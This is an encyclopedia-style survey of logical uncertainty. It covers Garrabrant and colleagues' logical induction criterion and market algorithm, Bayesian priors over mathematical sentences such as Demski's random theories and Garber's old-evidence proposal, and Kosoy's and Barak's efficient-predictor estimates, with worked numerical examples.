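A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.

A logical inductor is any market that satisfies this criterion.

The lower limit on net worth excludes traders that win only by taking unlimited risks. A trader could bet that each successive digit of π is odd, at 50 cents a share, and double its stake after each loss. Every win would recover the earlier losses and add a profit, so its gains would have no upper limit. But a losing run might be any length, so its losses would have no limit either, and the trader would not count as exploiting the market.

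Eells's bookmaker can still make money, but only a finite amount. A programmer could write the 87,653rd digit of π into a trader, which would then buy shares in the correct answer while they were cheap. Eventually the deductive process proves the digit's value, and the price has to approach a dollar fast enough to keep the trader's total profit finite. To make unlimited profits, a trader needs a pattern it can use to keep finding mispriced sentences. The criterion therefore requires prices to eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient algorithm could use in this way.

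### Constructing the prices

Such a market does not obviously exist, because its prices have to withstand infinitely many efficient traders. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines these traders into one, which they call a trading firm, and then chooses prices from which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm starts by listing the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program is efficient, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n, it runs each program up to its time limit. If the program produces a valid trading rule in time, the algorithm uses that rule. Otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficient trader is on the list with a time limit that it meets. Trader number k starts on day k, so the algorithm runs only n traders on day n.

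Next, the algorithm caps the losses. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. If an order could take the copy's losses past b dollars in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down until it could not. A copy that has already lost its whole budget in some plausible world stops trading. If the original trader would never lose as much as b dollars, the copy trades exactly as the original does.

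The trading firm's order is the sum of the orders from all these copies, with a weight of 1/2^(k+b) on the copy of trader k that has budget b. The sum includes every budget because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader might lose before it profits. The weights ensure that the firm never loses more than $2. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day those above a certain size have no effect, so the algorithm can treat the copies with those budgets as one and finish the sum.

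If any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the firm. Suppose the trader is number k on the list and always loses less than b dollars. The copy with that budget makes unlimited gains, and the firm receives 1/2^(k+b) of them. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total. So it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

The algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for this. Suppose we start with any trial set of prices for the sentences that the firm trades. We raise each price by the number of shares of that sentence the firm would buy at the trial prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, this adjustment is a continuous function from sets of prices to sets of prices. By Brouwer's theorem, any such function leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices,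 the firm orders no shares in a sentence unless it is buying them for a full dollar or selling them for nothing, and neither trade can make a profit.

With one sentence and two traders, we can find this price by hand. Let the sentence be that some distant digit of π is a 7, and let its price be p. One trader orders 0.1 − p shares, so it buys below 10 cents and sells above 10 cents. The other orders 0.3 − p shares. If the firm gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/4, its total order is

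½(0.1 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.125 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 1/6, or about 17 cents. At that price, one trader sells exactly what the other buys. If this happens with many digits, and about a tenth of them are 7s, the trader that values the shares at 30 cents will keep losing money. Its copies will use up their budgets, starting with the smallest, and the price will move towards 10 cents.

The exact solution may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm approximates it. It searches through sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm could gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The firm's gains over all days total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

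The construction does not use the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it would work even if the deductive process replaced the basic sentences with numbers and reported only facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The prices reflect facts about primes or programs only because some trader made money from those facts.

Each step is a finite calculation, so a computer could in principle produce the prices for any day, but the search is very slow. It tries many sets of prices and has to check each one against every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the firm trades. With 100 sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰, to check for each set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers, but they call it "abysmal" and say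 that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's ideal method, but its basic idea of weighting many predictors by their success is now common in statistics and machine learning.

### Believing theorems before their proofs

The best-known consequence of the criterion is provability induction. Suppose a program lists theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, writing down A_n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Then P_n(A_n) approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences are all disprovable instead, it approaches 0. The program need not be able to prove the sentences, and the proofs may be far longer than the sentences.

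Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. Let A_n be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the input n. Each A_n can be proved by running the program on n, but the proofs quickly become enormous. The sentences are still easy to write down, so for all large enough n, the price of A_n will be above 99 cents by day n, long before the deductive process proves A_n.

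The reason is that a trader could wait until a share in the day's sentence costs less than 95 cents, buy one, hold it until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then start again. Each purchase earns at least 5 cents, and the trader never has more than 95 cents at stake. If P_n(A_n) were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make infinitely many purchases and exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below a dollar.

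This trader needs two changes to satisfy the definitions. It has to vary its orders continuously, so it buys a fraction of a share when the price is just under the threshold. It also has to check efficiently whether the deductive process has proved a sentence, but that process may be too slow to follow day by day. The trader in the actual proof therefore spends only a limited time checking each day. It may detect that a sentence has been proved very late, but it always does so eventually, which is enough for its profits to grow without limit.

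Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to Hardy receiving formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often had no proofs for them. After Hardy had checked enough of them, he had reason to trust later ones he could not yet check. In a comment on Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, extended this to mathematical intuition in general. If people make accurate guesses about mathematics by some mental procedure, presumably some polynomial-time algorithm can follow it too. One of the traders would bet on those guesses, so the prices would eventually have to be at least as accurate.

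The day and the sentence number don't have to match. If an efficient program can list A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, another can list only the even-numbered sentences, so P_n(A_2n) must also approach 1. The same is true if we replace 2n by n² or 10n³ + 3. The prices also stay close to 1 on later days.

"Before" here refers to the number of days, not computing time. In the time the algorithm takes to compute its prices for day n, an ordinary computer could check a vast number of proofs. If the shortest proof of A_n grows only moderately with n, searching for it is quicker than running the inductor. The inductor is quicker when the length of the proofs grows faster than its own computing time, which does happen because provability induction puts no limit on that length.

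### Digits that nobody can predict

Provability induction does not apply to a list of sentences in which some are true, some are false, and no efficient program can tell which. Statements about the digits of π seem to form such a list only if the digits are distant enough. Known methods can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so on day n an efficient trader can calculate it and bet on the result. The price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n therefore approaches $0 or $1, depending on the digit, rather than staying near 10 cents.

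Garrabrant and colleagues instead choose positions using the fast-growing Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. The fourth is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, which is too large to write out in full, but the sentence "the digit at this position is a 7" is still short. As far as anyone knows, no efficient trader can predict these digits.

The theorem for such cases requires the sentences to be pseudorandom. A list of sentences, each of which has a proof or a disproof, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run share of true sentences is p, both in the whole list and in every infinite part of it that an efficient procedure could pick out. The procedure can use the market's prices as well as its own calculations, and it can weight some sentences more than others. Sentences whose truth depended on tosses of a biased coin would almost surely have this property. The theorem is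 that if an efficient program lists the sentences and they are pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(A_n) approaches p.

Suppose that the statements about the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, but that the price falls to 8 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to settle the digit, and repeat. After 1,000 bets it has paid at most $80 and received about $100, a profit of at least about $20. It may have losing runs, but the frequency of 7s among the digits it bets on approaches 1/10. The trader therefore exploits the market, because its losses are limited and its profits eventually keep growing by about 2 cents or more a bet. If the price instead kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell shares, taking in $150 for every thousand and paying out about $100. A logical inductor's price for the nth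 statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

The definition has to cover selections that depend on prices, because the trader looks at prices when choosing its bets. If 7s were more common than usual on days when the price was low, a trader could profit by buying on those days, even if prices were right on average.

The price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 10 cents only until the deductive process determines the digit, and then goes to $0 or $1.

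Nobody has proved that these statements are pseudorandom. Even a proof that π is normal would not show it, because normality concerns all the digits together and these digits are at very special positions. The algorithm does not have 10% built in, so if 12% of the digits at these positions were 7s, with no further pattern, the price would approach 12 cents.

The share of true sentences in a list may also never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster say that the same hard-to-predict digit is even. Each cluster makes up about 90% of the list up to that point, so at least 90% of all the sentences have been true by the end of a true cluster, and no more than about 10% by the end of a false one. A reasoner who prices the sentences in each new cluster at 50 cents will look badly calibrated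 most of the time, even though that price is reasonable until someone can calculate the cluster's digit. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by counting only selections that put limited weight on the sentences that arrive before earlier ones can be decided. If the digits are unpredictable, the prices approach 50 cents.

### No guarantee for any particular day

These theorems all describe what happens eventually, without giving dates. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable rule can give a date for every theorem. Suppose a computable rule named, for any sentence A and any margin ε, a day after which the price of A would stay above 1 − ε if A was a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence A is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of A and the other for a margin ε and a day after the rule's deadline for ε on which the price of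 A is 1 − ε or less.

If A is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search through prices finds nothing. If A is not a theorem, the search through prices succeeds, because a logical inductor's price for a sentence without a proof settles below 1. Either way, we would learn in a finite time whether A was a theorem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all the sentences of arithmetic, so no such rule can exist. This result applies to every logical inductor, however fast. Useful deadlines may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying how much faster prices could converge if the inductor spent more time on each day.

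The criterion also does not constrain the price of any one sentence on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that you could take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, and still have a logical inductor. Traders would profit from that day, but only by a finite amount. The same is true if you replace all the prices for the first trillion days. So the criterion does not determine what credence to have today that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, or how far Zhang's theorem should have raised anyone's credence in the twin prime conjecture. No finite record of prices could show that a market was not a logical inductor.

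Their algorithm does produce definite prices for each day, but the early ones mean little. On day n, it gives a price of 0 to any sentence, even "1 + 1 = 2", that none of the first n traders has an order for.

### Variations and later work

One can adapt the construction by changing the class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it works equally well with traders limited to linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to n. The prices would take less computation, but they might not reflect patterns that take longer to detect. The sentences can also be about things outside mathematics. If some described the bits of a webcam image, the inductor would predict the images and the theorems together.

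For a practical version, they proposed choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, and replacing the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. In 2016 they considered it an open empirical question whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. The theorems do not settle this because they assume that every efficient trader takes part and that the prices leave the firm almost no possible profit.

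The algorithm also cannot concentrate on a particular question. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it spend more time on related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a separate program might direct the research and consult a partly trained inductor about which other facts were likely to be relevant, but they described this as speculation.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, kept the same criterion and called it a partial solution. It acknowledged that the way the algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account of individual updates might exist. When a new theorem arrives, prices change because a huge mixture of traders has changed its orders, and there may be no short explanation of why a particular sentence's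 price rose from 40 cents to 60.

Ten years after the 2016 criterion appeared, Levine proposed using it as a source of credences for programs that read each other's source code. The sentence "the other program will cooperate" would have a price, which would change as the deductive process proved more about the other program's code. The theorems would support these credences over a long series of opponents that an efficient program could list, but they would allow any price for a single meeting with an unfamiliar program.

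## Bayesian probability distributions over mathematical sentences

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a coherent prior over all sentences and applies Bayes' rule to whatever it learns. Unlike a logical inductor, it therefore always has a short explanation for a change in its credences. On this view, handling logical uncertainty mostly means choosing the prior.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) notes that a prior over sentences is equivalent to a prior over complete theories. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A, so it describes one way that mathematics might be. The credence in A is the total probability of the theories that contain A. Learning B removes every theory that contains "not B" and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1.

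A prior can assign the axioms of arithmetic probabilities below 1, leaving the reasoner to learn them. Until it does, it can be uncertain about the digits of π. But calculating any given digit takes only finitely many axioms, so a reasoner that has conditioned on those axioms is certain of the digit, however far out it is. The Bayesian view therefore needs both a good prior and a way for a limited reasoner to use it.

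### Gaifman's condition

Coherence puts only a loose limit on universal sentences, such as "every whole number x has property φ". This sentence implies that the numbers from 0 to n all have the property, so it cannot be more probable than that, whatever n is. It could still be much less probable. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that closes the gap:

P(for every x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)).

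Gaifman's condition determines how much a reasoner can learn from examples. Suppose that a universal sentence has a prior probability of 0.2, and that its first million cases all hold with probability 0.25. Checking those cases raises the credence in the universal sentence to 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Under Gaifman's condition, the prior probability that all the checked cases hold falls towards 0.2 as the number of cases grows, so the credence approaches 1. If that probability stayed at 0.25 instead, further checks could never raise the credence above 80%. The other 20% would belong to theories in which 0, 1, 2 and so on all have the property but some unnamed object does not.

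Examples can't raise the probability of a universal sentence that starts at 0, because conditioning never raises a probability of 0. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore add a principle, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, that whatever is possible must have positive probability. They show that the strong form of this principle, which covers every sentence that logic alone does not refute, is incompatible with Gaifman's condition.

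Arithmetic gives an example of the clash. Let Q be a short list of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, and take the sentence "Q holds, and some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this sentence is logically consistent, so by the strong principle it has positive probability. But for any particular number, Q proves that the number encodes no such proof. The probability that Q holds and one of the first n numbers encodes such a proof is therefore 0 for every n, so by Gaifman's condition the whole sentence has probability 0.

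Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition but weaken the other, requiring positive probability only for sentences that are true in some interpretation where any two different functions differ on an input that the language can name. They prove that priors meeting both conditions exist. One can build such a prior by listing these sentences, choosing a suitable interpretation for each, and giving the kth interpretation a weight of 1/2ᵏ. If a reasoner already has credences in a few sentences, Hutter and colleagues recommend extending them to all sentences in the way that departs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

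If a language's only names are those of the whole numbers, Gaifman's condition forces a reasoner who is certain of Q to assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Calculation settles whether any particular number has a simple property. If every number has it, all the finite conjunctions have probability 1, so the universal sentence does too. If some number lacks it, the universal sentence has probability 0. Repeating this argument for each further "for every" or "there is" extends the result to all sentences of arithmetic. The reasoner would therefore know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that a prior of this kind has no computable approximation. A program whose guesses eventually settled on the right credences could be used to define arithmetical truth within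 arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible.

### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a prior that programs can approximate. He defines it by a process that builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so that short sentences are likelier than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
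3. Repeat forever.

The probability of A is the probability that the process ever keeps A. Every sentence A is settled after a finite number of draws, because the process eventually draws either A or "not A" when it can keep it. The resulting credences are coherent. Refutable sentences have probability 0 because the process never keeps them. Provable sentences have probability 1 because they never conflict with the theory, so the process keeps each one the first time it draws it. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because once the process keeps A, it can never keep "not B" and eventually keeps B.

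A miniature language shows how the numbers arise. Let its only sentences be A, "not A", B, "not B" and "A and B", each with a 1/5 chance on every draw. If A or "A and B" comes first, A is true, and if "not A" comes first, A is false. If B comes first, three sentences can still settle A, and two of them make it true. If "not B" comes first, the process has to reject "A and B", so A and "not A" are equally likely. The probability of A is therefore

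1/5 + 1/5 + (1/5 × 2/3) + (1/5 × 1/2) = 19/30,

or about 63%. B has the same probability by symmetry, and "A and B" has probability 14/30. Learning B thus raises the credence in A to 14/19, or about 74%. If the language had no sentence "A and B", both figures would be 50%. So the credences, and even whether B is evidence for A, depend on which sentences the grammar produces and how often.

Demski's process might draw any consistent sentence first, so every consistent sentence has positive probability. His prior therefore satisfies the strong form of Cournot's principle and must violate Gaifman's condition. Demski acknowledges that, as a result, a reasoner using this prior can see more and more instances of a generalization without its credence in the generalization approaching 1.

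Christiano found another fault, which Hahn (2013) describes in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ numbered, logically unrelated statements are true, its credence in any particular one should be about 0.9. But Demski's process effectively flips a fair coin for each statement it reaches, until it has used up the permitted number of falsehoods after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ flips. All the remaining statements then have to be true.

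If the process considered the statements in random order, each would have a 20% chance of getting a coin flip and an 80% chance of being forced true, which gives the correct probability of 0.9. But it tends to consider short sentences first, so statement number 0, and any other whose number has a short description, gets a credence of about 0.5. The reasoner expects half of these statements to be exceptions to a rule that holds 90% of the time, only because they are easy to describe.

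### Why no program can calculate such credences

Nobody can run Demski's process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A cleverer method would not help, since Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can calculate coherent credences that give the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. With such a program, one could build a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic by keeping sentences whose joint credence could be verified to be above 0, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

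Starting with some doubt about the axioms doesn't help. Suppose a program calculates a coherent prior that gives Q, the basic rules of addition and multiplication, a positive probability, even one in a billion. Then P(A and Q)/P(Q) is also computable, and it gives coherent credences in which Q has probability 1. Gödel's argument, as later strengthened, rules out such credences for Q as well as for Peano arithmetic. So a coherent prior that a program can calculate must give Q probability 0, and no evidence could ever change that.

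According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the resulting choice is between credences that nobody can compute and credences that are inconsistent. Those who want to keep the Bayesian account have tried to compromise by either approximating coherent credences in the limit or requiring coherence only among a limited set of sentences.

### Approximation in the limit

Demski approximates his prior by sampling. To estimate the probability of A, his program draws sentences as before, but after each draw it spends only a limited time t looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it drops the latest sentence. When A or "not A" turns up, the program records which one, increases t and starts again with an empty theory. A long enough search will find any contradiction, so inconsistent samples become rare and the share of samples containing A approaches A's probability under the prior.

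This avoids the uncomputability argument because the program gives no bound on the error in its current estimate. After a million samples, the estimate for a sentence might be 0.3, and then fall towards 0 once the searches are long enough to find a refutation. We can therefore never be sure that a credence is above 0, and we would need to be sure of this to construct a complete theory.

The approximation treats a theorem with a very long proof as if it were unprovable until t is large enough for the program to find the proof. Before then, according to Demski, credence in the theorem depends on how well the theorem fits the evidence. For example, credence in a generalization would tend to rise as the program found more true instances, although he says this cannot be made precise without further assumptions.

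But convergence guarantees nothing about the early estimates. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must assign probability 0 or 1 to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. A program that reported 0.9 until it had calculated the digit would still converge, as would one that reported 0.1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes this criticism of algorithms that become coherent only in the limit. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a blog post, treats choosing a coherent prior and using a quick calculation to predict a slow one as separate problems. Demski's theorem concerns the first problem, but estimating an uncalculated digit of π is an example of the second.

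### Coherence among the sentences considered

The other compromise constrains only the sentences that the reasoner has in mind. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, arrived at it from a puzzle about science. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If evidence E is already known, P(E) = 1, and conditioning on E changes no probabilities. The philosopher Clark Glymour concluded that Bayesians cannot explain how old evidence supports a new theory.

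Garber answers that Einstein learned a logical fact, that his theory H entails E, rather than E itself. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered H. Garber thought it absurd to call ignorance of logic irrational but not ignorance of fact. In his example, not knowing the first prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

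He first considers letting the reasoner set P(E given H) to 1 when it discovers that H entails E, and then adjust its other credences until they are coherent again. But this rule allows the credence in H to rise, fall or stay the same. It also fails on the Mercury case, because if E is already certain then P(E given H) is already 1 and nothing needs adjusting.

Garber therefore keeps ordinary conditioning and changes the language. He compares the Bayesian method to a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. One of these can be "H entails E", which we can call X. The calculator treats X as a single unit with no internal structure, so for the purposes of coherence X might be true or false, even if logic settles it. To give X some of its intended meaning, Garber adds one constraint:

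P(H and E and X) = P(H and X).

If H is true and H entails E, then E must be true. He proves that credences can satisfy this constraint over an infinite language of such sentences while giving every claim of entailment a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except claims that a tautology entails a contradiction.

Suppose Einstein had a credence of 0.2 in H and thought X had a 60% chance of being true if H was true and a 30% chance otherwise. Then P(X) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and learning X raises his credence in H to 0.12/0.36, or 33%. When E is certain, Garber's constraint holds automatically, so it does not favour these numbers over others. If Einstein had swapped the 60% and the 30%, learning X would have lowered his credence in H. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that solutions of this kind have serious internal problems and that standard Bayesianism can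 handle old evidence without them.

Gaifman took a related approach in 2004. As Demski describes it, probabilities apply only to a finite set of sentences and need to respect only deductions whose every step is in that set. Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. It equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, as Frank Nelson Cole showed in 1903, so Mersenne's beliefs about numbers implied that 0 = 1. On Gaifman's account, Mersenne's credences could still have been coherent, because the steps of that multiplication were not among the sentences he had considered.

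Checking a finite set of sentences for coherence of this sort is a finite task, so the uncomputability argument does not apply. The difficulty comes when the set grows. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, and then considers for the first time the steps of a proof that A implies B. The credence in B must now be at least as high as the credence in A. The reasoner could lower the credence in A, raise the credence in B, or do both, and Bayes' rule does not determine which, because the new steps had no probabilities before. Hahn proposes a function that would assign credences to any finite set of sentences, so that the reasoner could recalculate them whenever the set grew. The function would have to be fast, converge to coherent credences as the set grew, and give at least 2⁻ᴸ to any sentence of length L that coherence did not rule out. It would also have to give the right answer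 in the 90% example. The workshop produced several ideas but no complete proposal. One idea, from Christiano, was to give more weight to short sentences and then choose the coherent credences with the greatest entropy.

Christiano returned to the problem in a 2014 report, eight years before the paper on heuristic estimators. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2014), he suggested a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. He relaxed the requirement of logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited time, but tried to keep useful inferences. He also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so that a physical observation can be evidence about a mathematical fact. For example, a calculator's display can be evidence about a product that nobody has worked out by hand.

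### Recent work in philosophy

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring argue that Bayesians still have no satisfactory way to avoid logical omniscience. They say some proposals only replace it with another logical idealization, and others leave the reasoner with no logical competence at all. Garber's calculator seems open to the first complaint. Its user must still be certain of every tautology in the local language, although each extra basic sentence doubles the number of combinations of true and false to consider. Dropping that requirement too would lead to the second complaint, since the user could then be sure of both A and "not A".

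One middle position lets the reasoner's possibilities become more detailed as it thinks. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) spreads credences over descriptions devised by Hintikka, which list every way the world could be, up to a given depth of nested "for every" and "there is". Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that appear only at greater depth, so a reasoner can give them positive credence for a while without making a visible mistake. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* defends another middle position, which limits the ideal reasoner to what a computer could do. This standard is more demanding than theories of rationality for ordinary people but less demanding than full omniscience. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, combines probability with the theory of algorithms to describe fair bets on unproved statements, and finds that such bets remain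 partly subjective.

The choice of prior remains just as subjective. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a version that draws random programs instead of random sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method when applied to empirical questions. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* describes the prior that does best against an adversary who chooses which sentences are true, though its inventor prefers Demski's.

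None of these proposals gives a compelling reason for a credence of 1/10 that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. In Demski's prior, the credence can even depend on notation. Formal arithmetic often writes 7 as "the successor of" applied seven times to 0, which makes "the digit is a 7" a longer sentence than "the digit is a 1". The process is therefore likely to draw the sentence about 7 later, and until a proof settles the digit, the approximation will tend to favour 1.

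A Bayesian also has difficulty using arguments that fall short of proof. A Bayesian can condition on the theorem that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. But the theorem doubles the estimated number of twin primes only if the prior already treats primes as otherwise unrelated, and Demski's prior gets even the 90% example wrong. The Bayesian could instead condition on a number theorist having offered the argument, but would then need to have decided in advance how likely people are to come up with such an argument if its conclusion is true and if it is false. A heuristic estimator would take the argument itself as input.

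## Estimates judged against a class of efficient predictors

The fourth programme covers only large families of similar questions, each answerable by a finite calculation, whereas a Bayesian prior over sentences has to give a credence to every sentence in a formal language. In the fourth programme, an estimate is reasonable if no fast algorithm can predict its errors across a family.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a bet on whether a number is prime. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Neither of you can test it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, and you know that about one number in 16 of this size is prime. Ruling out the three divisors multiplies that chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). You accept because the bet breaks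 even at a 9% chance that the number is prime. The number is composite (271 × 28,099), so you lose.

The 24% was still a good estimate for someone with your limits. Roughly 24% of numbers about this size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so nobody who can check only those three divisors could profit from betting against you on many such plates, although a friend who also checked 7 could. A computer can quickly decide whether any number of this size is prime, so the only reasonable probabilities for someone with a computer are 0 and 1.

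Kosoy doubts that sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" have meaningful probabilities of this kind, because nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on such a sentence. The same doubt would apply to the twin prime conjecture.

### Barak's observers

The computer scientist Boaz Barak was working on a similar idea at the time. In *Computational Bayesianism, Sums of Squares, and Unicorns* (2016), he asks what "the probability that 2⁸¹⁷¹²³⁵⁷ − 1 is prime" could mean when we have all the relevant information but cannot easily extract the answer. He develops the idea using the planted clique problem.

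Suppose a graph has a million points, and a fair coin toss decides whether each pair is joined by a line. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. The largest clique in this graph almost certainly has fewer than 40 points. Now suppose 100 points are picked at random and all the missing lines between them are added. The finished graph almost certainly determines which points were picked, since it has no other clique of that size. But the known polynomial-time methods for finding a clique planted this way work only when its size is at least on the order of √n for a graph of n points, which is about 1,000 here.

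An observer who ignores the graph can assign point 17 a probability of 1 in 10,000 of being in the clique. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016), a post by Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, explains how an observer with a little more time can improve on this by counting lines. A typical point has about 500,000 lines, with a standard deviation of 500, and a clique point has about 50 more on average. A count of 501,000 is about 1.2 times as likely for a point in the clique as for one outside it, so if point 17 has that many lines, its probability should rise to about 1.2 in 10,000. Counting triangles would allow further adjustments. An observer with unlimited time would find the clique and assign a probability of 0 or 1.

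Barak requires the estimates of all these observers to be calibrated, meaning that the average estimate over many graphs equals the average of the true values. This alone is a weak requirement, since the observer who always answers 1 in 10,000 meets it. Requiring calibration for a second quantity too would force the observer to take into account how many lines point 17 has. This quantity is 0 if point 17 is outside the clique, and otherwise is the number of its lines minus 500,000. Its true average is about 50/10,000, or 0.005, but the estimates of an observer who gives point 17 the same probability however many lines it has will average almost 0.

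*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) extends the requirement to every low-degree polynomial, meaning a sum of terms that each multiply together only a few facts about lines and clique membership. This determines the estimates almost completely. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) states the condition as a requirement that the estimates have the right correlation with every low-degree test of the graph.

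A limited observer also cannot tell whether anyone planted a clique. Even for a random graph with no planted clique, the observer must still assign a probability that point 17 is in the clique. Barak compares this to the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. He and his colleagues therefore require the average estimate over graphs without a planted clique to equal the true average over graphs with one, a condition they call pseudo-calibration.

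### Estimates that no simple proof can fault

An estimate should also be consistent with whatever its observer can prove. If there is no line between points 17 and 27, for example, the probability that both are in the clique should be 0. In an earlier post, *A different type of pseudo* (Windows on Theory, 2015), Barak proposes limiting the observer to a restricted proof system called sum-of-squares. Its proofs add and multiply inequalities between low-degree polynomials, and use the fact that a square is never negative. A pseudo-expectation is a set of estimates that no such proof, up to a chosen degree, can show to be wrong.

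Such estimates can pass even when they are impossible. For example, let x, y and z each be 1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. Suppose the estimates are 0 for each of x, y and z, and −1/2 for each of the products xy, yz and xz. Each pair then differs with probability 3/4, so the expected number of differing pairs is 2.25, which exceeds the maximum of two.

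An observer who can use only squares of expressions such as a + bx + cy + dz cannot detect this. The estimate for that square is

a² + ½[(b − c)² + (c − d)² + (b − d)²],

which is never negative. No real probabilities for the eight combinations of x, y and z could give these estimates. We would need a probability of 3/16 for each of the six mixed combinations and −1/16 for each of the two in which all three values are equal.

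An observer who can also square expressions containing products will find the error. The square of 1 + xy + yz + xz simplifies to 4(1 + xy + yz + xz), because x², y² and z² are all 1. The estimates give this square a value of 4(1 − 1.5) = −2, but a square can't be negative.

Barak and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree, almost every large random graph has a pseudo-expectation that describes a clique of nearly √n points. Sum-of-squares proofs of that degree therefore cannot rule out such a clique, even though the largest real one has only about 2 log₂ n points. Pseudo-calibration supplied the estimates, and most of the work was proving that squares never receive negative ones. Earlier researchers' guesses at suitable estimates respected firm constraints, such as the one on points 17 and 27, but not weak statistical ones, such as the effect of a point having many lines.

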